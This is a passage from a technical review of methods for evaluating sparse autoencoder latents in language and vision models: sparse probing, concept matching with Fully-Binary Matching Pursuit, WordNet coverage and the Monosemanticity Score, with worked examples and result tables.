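| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
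| Changed test data | Eight tasks with translated or altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

The SAE probes did better with 128 latents than with 16, and with SAEs that allow more active latents per input. The number of latents in the dictionary made little difference.

A latent that detects a concept well in one setting can fail in another. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it was not active on the French phrase at all. The vision equivalent would be a latent that detects umbrellas in photographs but not in drawings.

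Much of the SAE probes' gain from pooling over tokens disappeared when the baselines pooled too. When both used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this share to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baselines a learned weighted average over all the tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

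The 113 tasks have since become a benchmark for comparing SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same language-model SAE five times with different random seeds. Two one-latent accuracies had to differ by about 3.5 percentage points for the difference to be reliable on the older five-dataset benchmark, but by only 0.4 points on the 113 tasks. Close variants of one design were still hard to separate, even on the larger benchmark. On the older benchmark, ranking such variants with one latent and with ten gave partly opposite orders (correlation −0.4).

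### Does losing to a dense probe count against SAEs?

One objection to the study is that it used the same layer for every task. A model may represent a concept with one or two latents at another layer but only through many weak signals at layer 20. A dense probe, which uses the whole activation vector, can combine those signals, but a sparse probe misses most of them. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, so the choice may have favoured the baselines. A fairer test would use validation data to select a layer for each method. The choice of layer may matter less for probes with 128 latents, which can also combine many weak signals.

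Even a perfect SAE might do worse than a dense probe. A dense probe learns the direction that best predicts the labels, while an SAE is meant to recover the directions the model uses. If the model represents grammaticality slightly differently from how the annotators define it, a latent that captures the model's version exactly will still misclassify some test sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

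One of their experiments supports this objection. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they used a majority vote of three language models to find labels that were probably wrong. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the corrected labels more often than a dense logistic regression probe did, apparently because the dense probe had learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

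*Position* (2025) argues that the negative results apply to using SAEs to test for known concepts, rather than to discover unknown ones. Testing for a known concept requires labels, and someone with labels can train a dense probe instead. SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know what to look for, such as when they want to find unexpected cues that a medical model relies on.

This reply is reasonable, but the negative results still matter. If an SAE is meant to list a model's concepts, it should include the ones that people already know the model represents, and a large gap between a sparse and a dense probe suggests that the SAE has missed or distorted one. Discoveries made with SAEs should also be compared with baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to discover that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, but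 they could find the same flaw with logistic regression. They still saw two advantages for SAEs: tools for describing latents already exist, and an SAE can separate several cues where a dense probe gives only one direction.

To decide whether a latent stands for a concept, the score of a probe on that latent alone matters more than whether it beats a dense probe. A latent with an AUC of 0.97 is a good candidate even if a dense probe reaches 0.99.

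### Evidence from vision models

Choi and colleagues ran sparse probes on CLIP and DINOv2 with six image datasets: ImageNet, SUN397 (scenes), Food-101, Caltech-256 (objects), DTD (textures) and RAF-DB (facial expressions). They treated each class as a separate yes-or-no task and ranked latents by rescaled mean difference on 50 training images per class. They used the latent's activation as the score when probing one latent, and fitted a logistic regression when probing five.

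The ConSDL paper compared seven ways of making sparse codes, each with 12,288 latents, of which about 128 were active at a time. Three of these methods are less familiar. MP-SAE picks latents one at a time, always choosing the one that best explains what is left of the embedding. iSAE is a TopK variant that allows negative activations. ConSDL, the paper's own method, solves an optimisation problem for each embedding instead of using an encoder, and is meant to learn the same latents in every training run.

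The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold drops to include more of the class. It gives lower scores than ROC AUC for rare classes. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept and a latent ranks it 50th, the ROC AUC is 0.95, but the precision at that rank is only 2%. Scores from the language tasks and the vision tasks are therefore not comparable.

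| Method | CLIP, one latent | CLIP, five | DINOv2, one latent | DINOv2, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Matryoshka | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| MP-SAE | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| iSAE | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

A random ordering of the images would score about 0.03 on average across the six datasets, so single latents carry substantial class information. For every method except iSAE, going from one latent to five adds only 0.03 to 0.10. No method is best in every case, and the plain ReLU SAE is always within 0.04 of the best. The very low one-latent scores for iSAE may come from the scoring. If a latent is positive for one class and negative for another, its activation has a large magnitude for both, and only a fitted classifier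 can use the sign.

Choi and colleagues did not report scores for single coordinates of the raw embeddings or for untrained SAEs, so their results do not show how much the SAEs contributed. The untrained baseline is important because Korznikov and colleagues' partly frozen SAEs did well on sparse probes of language models.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) compared SAE latents with other unsupervised methods in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on DINOv3 patch embeddings from ImageNet, then looked for the best single latent for each object class in ADE20K, a dataset with a class label for every pixel. They report the share of classes for which some latent has an average precision of at least 0.3. They also report the fraction by which a one-latent probe reduces cross-entropy compared with always predicting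 the class's frequency, which equals the probe's usable information divided by its maximum possible value.

| Method | Reduction in cross-entropy | Mean average precision | Classes with a latent at 0.3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clusters | 0.1% | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 25.9% | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 20.9% | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| ReLU SAE | 44.1% | 0.224 | 26.4% |

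The SAE did much better on all three measures. It had far more latents than there were principal components, but k-means had just as many clusters and did worst, so the number of candidates alone does not explain the result. Still, about three quarters of the classes had no latent that reached 0.3. With a Matryoshka SAE, 40.5% of classes had a latent that reached 0.3, although its reconstruction error was more than three times as high.

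Beattie and colleagues also tried a form of discovery, ranking latents by how well each one's maximum activation over an image separated two subspecies of *Heliconius* butterflies. The top latents corresponded to markings that experts already use to tell the subspecies apart. This supports the argument for discovery, though only for known traits.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that, in language models, sparse SAE probes rarely beat strong classifiers on raw activations. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Beattie and colleagues made that comparison. The closest evidence from vision models is the mixed results from Filus and Pokuciński and from Olson and colleagues, for probes over the whole code. The best SAE design also differed between vision and language. In Choi and colleagues' tests, MP-SAE had the highest five-latent scores on both vision models but the lowest on both language models.

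### What a high one-latent score means

A high score shows that one latent predicts the label well on this dataset, but not that the latent represents the concept. It may even represent the opposite, because selecting latents by mean difference ignores the sign of the difference. When Kantamneni and colleagues probed for whether a historical figure was male, the best latent responded to references to women.

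The latent may also detect something that merely correlates with the concept. A latent for strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama presidency with an AUC of 0.78, and one that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished AI-written from human-written texts with an AUC of 0.82.

The negative examples largely determine which of these mistakes a test can reveal. Gurnee and colleagues use the example of probing for politicians. If all the negatives are names of other people, a neuron for anything political will look like a neuron for politicians. If the negatives are random words, a neuron for people in general will look like one too.

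A latent with a high score may also respond to other things. Suppose a latent detects every umbrella and every parachute, and nothing else. On a test set with 200 photographs of umbrellas and none of parachutes, its F1 is 1. Adding 200 photographs of parachutes lowers its precision to 50% and its F1 to 0.67.

High precision with low recall may mean that a latent represents a narrower concept than the one being probed, as with the parrot latent. Gurnee and colleagues add that high recall with low precision can mean either a broader concept or a polysemantic neuron. The scores alone cannot distinguish between these, so a researcher has to check whether the false positives have anything in common.

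## Matching latents to human-annotated concepts

Matching is a simpler way to use labels than sparse probing because it fits no weights. It treats a latent's activity as a yes-or-no prediction of whether the concept is in the image, then looks for the latent, or small set of latents, whose predictions best agree with the annotations.

### Network Dissection and TCAV

The idea is older than SAEs. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared single units of convolutional networks with more than a thousand labelled concepts, from colours to objects and scenes. For each unit they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. They enlarged the unit's map of activations to the size of the image, kept the positions above the threshold as a mask, and compared this mask with the region that carries the label. Their measure was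 intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one of them. It is closely related to F1:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}.$$

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeded 0.04, equivalent to an F1 of about 0.08. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cut-off as surprisingly low and notes that even Bau and colleagues' best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.30. The activation threshold partly explains these low scores. A unit that is active at 0.5% of positions cannot have an IoU above 0.1 with a concept that fills 5% of the pixels, even if it is active only within that concept. Bau and colleagues found that other IoU cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

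The method's accuracy depends on its list of concepts. Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained on scenes, compared with 91% of labels written by people. They accepted only 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer, because the dataset had too few colours and textures to describe what those units respond to.

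One of their experiments shows why matching differs from linear probing. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, making each new unit a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The rotation lost no information, and a linear classifier can undo it by adjusting its weights, so the layer was exactly as useful for classification as before.

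TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") allows a concept to lie along any direction in a network's activation space. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to separate a network's activations on, say, striped images from its activations on random ones. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "striped". For each picture of a zebra, they checked whether a small step in that direction raised the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which it did. Even a random set of images produces a direction, so they repeated the training with different random images, typically 500 times, and tested whether the score differed reliably from 0.5.

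TCAV finds a direction for any concept a researcher supplies, whereas matching is limited to the latents an SAE has already learned. Matching can therefore show that an SAE has no good latent for a concept.

### Choosing the best single latent

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used matching to evaluate SAEs on language models trained on chess and Othello games. A program can compute the exact board position, so labels such as "there is a knight on f3" are free of error. For each board property, they found the latent with the highest F1, then averaged these scores over all properties.

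Klotz and colleagues do much the same with photographs, in three steps:

1. For every latent, mark each image 1 if the latent's activation is above zero, and 0 otherwise.
2. Compute the F1 between these marks and the labels for each concept.
3. Keep the latent with the highest F1 for each concept, and average the scores over all concepts.

They call this one-to-one matching, although the same latent can be the best match for several concepts. A latent for yellow might match "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" if the SAE has nothing more specific. The latent would score poorly on each concept if many yellow birds lacked that marking.

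### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

A single latent may cover only some of the images that show a concept. SAEs can split a concept into several latents, each for a different kind of example. They can also learn a general latent that doesn't activate on some examples of its concept, which researchers call absorption. For instance, a "bird" latent might be inactive on parrots because the SAE has a separate latent for them. In both cases, the concept is present whenever at least one of the latents is active.

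Klotz and colleagues look for such sets with an algorithm called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit. It keeps two lists of images. The approximation contains the images on which the chosen latents are active, and starts empty. The residual contains the images with the concept that the chosen latents have missed so far, and starts with all of them. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Score every latent against the residual with $F_\beta$, a variant of F1, and select the latent with the highest score.
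2. Remove the images on which this latent is active from the residual (residual AND NOT latent).
3. Add those images to the approximation (approximation OR latent).
4. Compute the F1 of the new approximation against the full set of labels. If it is no higher than before, discard the latent and stop. Otherwise keep the latent and continue, up to a maximum of k latents.

The selection score can give precision more weight than recall:

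$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2 FN + FP}.$$

With β = 1, this is the ordinary F1 score. With β = 0.5, a missed image counts a quarter as much as a false positive. This makes sense because later latents can add missed images to the approximation, but nothing can remove false positives from it.

Suppose that a concept appears in images 1–4 and that the SAE has three latents.

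| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on images | 1–2 | 3–5 | 1–7 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| F0.5 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| F0.5 against the residual, once A is chosen | 0 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

One-to-one matching picks C, with an F1 of 0.73, although C is active on three images without the concept. The pursuit with β = 0.5 starts with A, which has no false positives. This leaves images 3 and 4 in the residual. B now scores highest, partly because C is penalized for being active on images 1 and 2, which A already covers. Together, A and B are active on images 1–5, with four true positives and one false positive, so the F1 is 0.89. The residual is then empty and no other latent can raise the F1, so the search stops.

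With β = 1, the pursuit would have started with C, emptied the residual immediately and stopped at 0.73. Klotz and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the CUB attributes. Selecting by F1 gave a good score with one latent but soon stopped improving, while lower values of β needed more latents but reached higher final scores. They chose β = 0.5 as a compromise.

The printed formula for the final score joins the chosen latents with the symbol for AND. This appears to be a misprint, because the algorithm uses OR. Latents A and B are never active on the same image, so joining them with AND would give an F1 of zero.

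However, because the pursuit combines latents only with OR, it cannot recover some concepts that are split across latents. In Klotz and colleagues' example, "striped belly" is split between a stripes latent and a belly latent, and both must be active for the concept to be present. Suppose that among 100 birds the stripes latent is active on 30, the belly latent on 40, and both on the 12 birds with striped bellies. The stripes latent alone has an F1 of 0.57. Adding the belly latent with OR lowers it to 0.34, so the pursuit stops after one latent. A linear probe could identify all 12 birds without error by adding the two activations and requiring a high total. The pursuit works better when the latents cover different cases, such as striped bellies in sparrows and in woodpeckers.

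Karvonen and colleagues also combined latents with OR, but without a search. For each property, they selected every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 in 1,000 games. They then predicted the property in another 1,000 games whenever any of those latents was active.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched in the opposite direction, starting from a neuron and looking for a combination of concepts, joined with AND, OR and NOT, that matched it. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", but Mu and Andreas found that it responded to most kinds of sports field. Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the mean IoU of the 512 neurons in one layer from 0.059 to 0.099. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of these neurons and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. A combination can therefore fit well without having a single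 meaning, and the same risk arises when an algorithm combines latents to fit a label.

### Chance matches in large dictionaries

A larger dictionary offers more candidates for every concept, so its best match tends to score higher even if the SAE has learned nothing. Suppose a random latent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching an F1 of 0.3 with a particular concept. If the latents are independent, the chance that at least one reaches that score is 12% with 128 latents and 98% with 4,096. Klotz and colleagues select and score latents on the same labels, so chance matches inflate the score.

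They measured the effect with an untrained TopK SAE, whose weights are random. Its matching score rose steadily as the number of latents increased from 128 to 4,096, on both CUB and COCO and with both CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings. They therefore subtract an untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's score, using the same matching method for both.

Suppose a trained SAE scores 0.30 with 256 latents and 0.34 with 4,096, while untrained SAEs of the same sizes score 0.08 and 0.15. The raw score rises with dictionary size, but the adjusted score (trained minus untrained) falls from 0.22 to 0.19.

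Subtracting the untrained SAE's score corrects for chance matches, but it also removes credit for concepts that the vision model had already made easy to find. The untrained latents are random mixtures of the numbers in a real embedding, so some will respond to whatever already stands out there, such as a bird's main colour. The adjusted score is therefore a reasonable measure of what training the SAE adds, but not of how well the final latents match the labels.

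### Results by design, size and sparsity

Klotz and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on class-token embeddings, separately for CUB and COCO. Allowing up to three latents per concept scored better than one-to-one matching for every kind of SAE, on both datasets and with both vision models. Selection with β = 0.5 tended to do best. The advantage over single latents was especially large for DINOv2 on CUB, where one-to-one scores were low at every dictionary size.

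The best dictionary size depended on the dataset and the design. The table describes the adjusted scores.

| SAE | CUB, CLIP | CUB, DINOv2 | COCO, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 latents | Peaks at 512 | Stable or rising at large sizes |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Peaks at 256, then partly recovers | Stable or rising at large sizes |
| TopK | Peaks at 2,048 | Rises up to 2,048 | Rises, then levels off |
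| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises up to 4,096 | Rises up to 4,096 | Levels off around 2,048 |

The COCO scores were higher overall. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the labels, since COCO has fewer concepts and a giraffe differs from an umbrella more than one bird breast pattern differs from another. The DINOv2 results on COCO were similar to those for CLIP, except that JumpReLU SAEs with 128 or 256 latents did barely better than untrained ones.

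Simple arithmetic may explain part of the decline in large dictionaries on CUB. All the designs except JumpReLU allowed 32 active latents per image, so the average latent is active less often as the dictionary grows. An average attribute appears in about 10% of the photographs (32 of 312 attributes per image). If a latent is active on a fraction $f$ of the images and an attribute appears in a fraction $c$, the F1 cannot exceed

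$$\frac{2\min(f,c)}{f+c}.$$

| Dictionary size | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images on which the average latent is active | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Highest possible F1 with an average attribute | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The limit is highest at 256 and 512 latents, where Matryoshka and BatchTopK did best. The limit also shows how a set of latents can help in a large dictionary, since three average latents out of 4,096 could reach 0.37 if they were never active together.

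This cannot be the whole explanation, because some latents are active far more often than average and TopK kept improving up to 2,048 latents. The sparsity experiments are also evidence against it. Klotz and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents and allowed 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 to be active. At 128, the average latent is active on 12.5% of images, which would permit an F1 of 0.90. Yet the adjusted score on CUB was highest with 16 or 32 active latents and dropped sharply above that, while on COCO it was stable up to 32 and then fell. A higher limit admits weaker activations, which matching counts as fully active.

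Overfitting may also contribute, since CUB is such a small dataset. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs got worse at reconstructing test images on CUB as their dictionaries grew, but not on COCO.

The number of latents per concept mattered less than how the algorithm chose them. Klotz and colleagues compared the pursuit with a simple method that takes the k latents with the highest individual F1. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 latents on COCO, ten latents chosen by the simple method had an adjusted score of 0.16, while the pursuit, choosing at most ten, scored 0.40. With 256 latents, the scores were 0.08 and 0.34. The simple method must use all ten latents, so their false positives accumulate, whereas the pursuit can stop early.

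Klotz and colleagues set the default maximum at three latents, beyond which the pursuit's average score changed little. When they allowed up to 20 for a TopK SAE on CUB, half of the attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten. They suggest that the SAE has not properly learned an attribute that needs so many latents.

Even with several latents, the scores on CUB stayed well below those of the linear probes mentioned earlier. The probes use the embeddings' exact values, can give negative weight to evidence against a concept, and can require several signals at once, as in the striped-belly example. The gap therefore reflects both what the SAE lost and what the matching rule cannot express. A linear probe on the sparse code would help separate the two.

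### Is it fair to discard magnitudes?

Marking a latent as active whenever it is above zero can make a good detector look poor. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 on each of 100 photographs of horses and 0.2 on each of 200 photographs of dogs. With a threshold of zero, it has a precision of one third and an F1 of 0.5 for "horse", but a threshold of 1 would separate the horses from the dogs perfectly.

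Klotz and colleagues defend the penalty, arguing that a latent that encodes different concepts at different strengths has not separated them properly. This standard is sensible for reading the code as a list of the concepts in an image, because a dog in the image would put this latent on the list, but it is harsh if one is willing to look up a threshold for each latent.

To see whether activation magnitudes would help, they tried non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit. It also chooses latents one at a time, but by how strongly their raw activations correlate with the part of the labels that the latents already chosen don't explain. With three latents per concept, it was competitive on COCO at small and moderate dictionary sizes, but Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit overtook it at the largest. On CUB it was hardly better than on an untrained SAE, and with one latent it was worse. It also did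 less well in their tests with edited images.

These results show that correlation with raw activations is a poor way to choose latents for this task, but they leave open whether magnitudes are useful. Klotz and colleagues' matching score uses only whether latents are active, so it favours an algorithm that selects them on the same basis. A closer test would keep yes-or-no matching but choose a threshold for each latent on separate images.

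Karvonen and colleagues tried thresholds from zero to 90% of each latent's maximum activation, using the same percentage for all latents. The best threshold was usually 0, 10% or 20%, which suggests that zero is often close to the best choice, at least for board games. Zero may be a worse choice for a TopK SAE on photographs, because a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents active even when the last few are weak.

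Activation magnitudes can also be unreliable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of general and specific latents, such as one for birds and one for chickens, in several kinds of vision SAE. They found a "soft" form of absorption, in which a strongly active specific latent tends to weaken the general one without switching it off. The strength of the general latent's activation is then a poor guide to how clearly the image shows a bird. Yes-or-no matching is unaffected as long as the general latent's activation stays above zero.

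A unit can have convincing top examples and still be a very poor detector. Beattie and colleagues measured how often the 16 image patches that score highest for a k-means cluster or an SAE latent belong to the same object class, and found 80% for the clusters and 75% for the latents. But in the earlier comparison over all patches, the clusters had a far lower mean average precision than the latents.

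### Matching latents to the WordNet hierarchy

A latent may match a concept that is broader than any single label. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such latents with WordNet, the hierarchy behind the ImageNet classes. They trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers, and recorded the set $C$ of ImageNet classes that activate each latent. The lowest common hypernym (LCH), $h$, is the narrowest WordNet concept that includes all of these classes. If $L(h)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes under $h$, then

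$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}, \qquad \text{LCH height} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{\omega \in C} \text{dist}(\omega, h),$$

where dist counts the steps from a class up to $h$. The full name of the first measure is ontological coverage. It gives the share of the broader concept's classes that activate the latent, and the height indicates how general the concept is.

Suppose a concept has ten ImageNet classes, each two steps below it. A latent that is active for all ten has a coverage of 1 and a height of 2. If it is active for only nine, and those nine share no narrower concept, its coverage is 0.9. But if it is active for all ten and for one unrelated class, the lowest common hypernym might be as broad as "artefact". With 500 classes under that concept, the coverage would be 11/500, or about 0.02. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that a single stray class can penalise a latent too heavily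 in this way.

A latent that is active for only one class always has a coverage of 1, because the narrowest concept that includes the class is the class itself. Its height is 0, which is why Olson and colleagues read the two measures together. A latent that was active for all 1,000 classes would also have a coverage of 1, with the top of the hierarchy as its concept.

At layer 24, most latents were active either for a single class or for many dissimilar ones. One exception was active for seven species of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies that ImageNet has 59 bird classes. Layer 36 had 90 latents that were active for more than one class and had a coverage of 1, including latents for whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays.

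Olson and colleagues then added two baselines, again counting over all 40 layers.

| | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Original DINOv2 neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

The SAE latents clearly did better than both baselines. If the original neurons had matched at the same rate as the latents, about 60 of them would have had a coverage above 0.99. The table does not show that the neurons are worse than random vectors, because fewer than one neuron would be expected to match at the random vectors' rate. The 479 matching latents are only about one in a thousand. Unless Olson and colleagues left out the one-class latents, some of the 479 match an ordinary ImageNet class rather than a broader concept.

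A latent with low coverage may still be coherent, since the vision model may group things differently from WordNet. Grandien and colleagues built hierarchies from the latents by checking which ones were usually active when another was. In an SAE trained on CLIP, they found a general latent for "pool" with more specific latents for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards below it. CLIP learned from captions, which use the same word for a swimming pool and a pool table, whereas WordNet is organised by meaning and separates the two.

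## Polysemanticity scores and what they leave out

Sparse probing and matching can only link a latent to concepts that someone has labelled. Polysemanticity scores avoid this limit by measuring only how similar a latent's activating images are to one another. This assumes that a latent with one meaning responds to similar images. The scores differ mainly in their definition of similarity.

### The Monosemanticity Score

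*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduced the Monosemanticity Score (MS). It compares images in the embedding space of an outside encoder, a separate vision model that supplies the similarities. For one latent and a set of $N$ images, the calculation has three steps:

1. Embed every image with the outside encoder and compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of each pair.
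2. Rescale the latent's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result $\tilde a_n$ for image $n$.
3. Average the similarities, weighting each pair by the product of its two rescaled activations:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

Suppose three images have rescaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the third has similarities of 0.1 and 0.2 with them. The pairs get weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the MS is 0.76, while the unweighted average is 0.40.

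MS needs no labels and no decision about how many top images to inspect. However, many weak activations together can outweigh the strong ones. If a latent has an activation of 1 on 100 images and 0.1 on another 1,000, pairs of strongly activating images have only a quarter of the total weight. A latent with very consistent top images can therefore get a low score.

A preprint by Pach and colleagues gives the formula with the number of pairs as the denominator. They can't have used this version to compute their results, because a latent active on 1% of images could then never score above about 0.0001, and they report scores close to 1.

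To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs and took the majority. The majority chose the unit with the higher MS in 82.8% of pairs. This share was 56.6%, little better than chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

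The overall agreement rate is probably too high for ordinary use, because the study included roughly equal numbers of small and large score differences. In one typical SAE, the scores had a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so two randomly chosen latents would differ by about 0.2. For differences of 0.1 to 0.3, people agreed with the score about 70% of the time. The study also asked people only about similarity, which is what the score measures, and did not test whether they could name a concept.

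### How the outside encoder enters the result

Pach and colleagues computed MS with two outside encoders, DINOv2 and a smaller version of CLIP. The table gives the scores for raw neurons in CLIP's last layer and for Matryoshka SAEs trained on that layer.

| | Raw neurons | SAE, same width | 4 times as wide | 16 times | 64 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean MS with DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
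| Best MS with DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Mean MS with CLIP | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Best MS with CLIP | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The same neurons score 0.01 with one encoder and 0.48 with the other. CLIP's embeddings all point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated photographs have a high cosine similarity. Filus and Pokuciński measured the average similarity between images as 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. When they used these models as outside encoders, MS was also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

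An MS of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without the encoder's average similarity $\bar s$. A simple correction is $(\text{MS} - \bar s)/(1 - \bar s)$, which is 0 for a random set of images and 1 for identical ones. Using the raw neurons' score as $\bar s$ changes the means for the SAE that is four times as wide from 0.23 and 0.62 to 0.22 and 0.27, which removes most of the difference between the encoders. The user study is consistent with this, since people agreed with a CLIP-based difference of 0.2 to 0.3 about as often as with a DINOv2-based difference of 0.5 to 0.6.

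The raw neurons' scores are also suspect. With DINOv2, the best and the worst neuron both score 0.01. Neurons take negative as well as positive values, so rescaling gives an ordinary image a value near 0.5 instead of 0. A pair of ordinary images then has a weight of about 0.25, compared with at most 1 for the strongest pair. Because there are far more ordinary pairs, the score is close to the average similarity of random photographs, whatever the neuron's top images look like. Latents avoid this because they are zero on most images. Some of the gap between neurons and latents may therefore reflect how often they are zero rather than how many meanings they have.

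The best score can also be misleading. It reaches 1.00 in the widest SAE, while the mean falls to 0.13. A wider SAE has more latents, and so more chances of an extreme value, and a latent active on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.

Even after correction for the average similarity, the score still depends on which images the encoder represents as similar. CLIP might rate swimming pools and billiard tables as fairly similar, as the earlier "pool" latent suggests, while DINOv2 might not. If the encoder is also the model the SAE was trained on, as in most of Filus and Pokuciński's comparisons, a latent can score well by grouping images that the model already represents as similar, even if no person would group them.

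Rankings can also change when labels define similarity. *Beyond the Hard Budget* reports MS alongside class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common ImageNet class. In the weighted version, strong activations count more. For TopK SAEs with 32 active latents, the results were:

| Vision model | Mean MS | Weighted purity |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
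| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The supervised model has the lowest MS but the highest purity. This may be because it learned to group images by class, and images of one class can look quite different.

### Similar images and named concepts

A high MS does not imply that a latent matches a named concept, and a good match does not imply a high MS.

Suppose a latent for "striped" is equally active on images of a zebra, a shirt and a road crossing, and each pair of these images has a similarity of 0.3. The weights are all equal, so the MS is 0.3, and it would still be 0.3 if the latent were active on 100 such images. If those 100 were all the striped images in the dataset, the latent would mark the concept perfectly despite its score.

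Suppose a latent is active only on ten nearly identical photographs of one yellow-bellied species. If the similarities between these photographs are around 0.9, the latent's MS is also around 0.9. If the dataset has 100 photographs of birds with yellow bellies, the latent misses 90 of them.

| | "Striped" latent | One-species latent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept to be found | Striped | Yellow belly |
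| Images with the concept | 100 | 100 |
| Images on which the latent is active | 100 | 10 |
| MS | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 10% |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The one-species latent may be an excellent detector of its species. But its score would mislead anyone looking for a "yellow belly" latent, because MS gives almost no weight to images on which a latent is inactive, so it cannot reveal examples the latent misses.

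A low score is just as ambiguous. Suppose a third latent is active on 50 images of cellphones and 50 of rulers, and the similarity between images is 0.6 within each group and 0 across groups. Its MS is 0.3, the same as the "striped" latent's, although it is polysemantic and the "striped" latent is not.

In real SAEs, latents for narrow concepts also tend to score higher. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal photographs with a full taxonomy. The three latents in its smallest dictionary had an average MS of 0.06. Those that appeared only in the largest dictionary averaged 0.24, and their top images tended to come from narrower branches of the taxonomy. A latent for all birds may track its concept just as well as one for a single family of birds, but its images vary more.

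### Looking for separate groups of images

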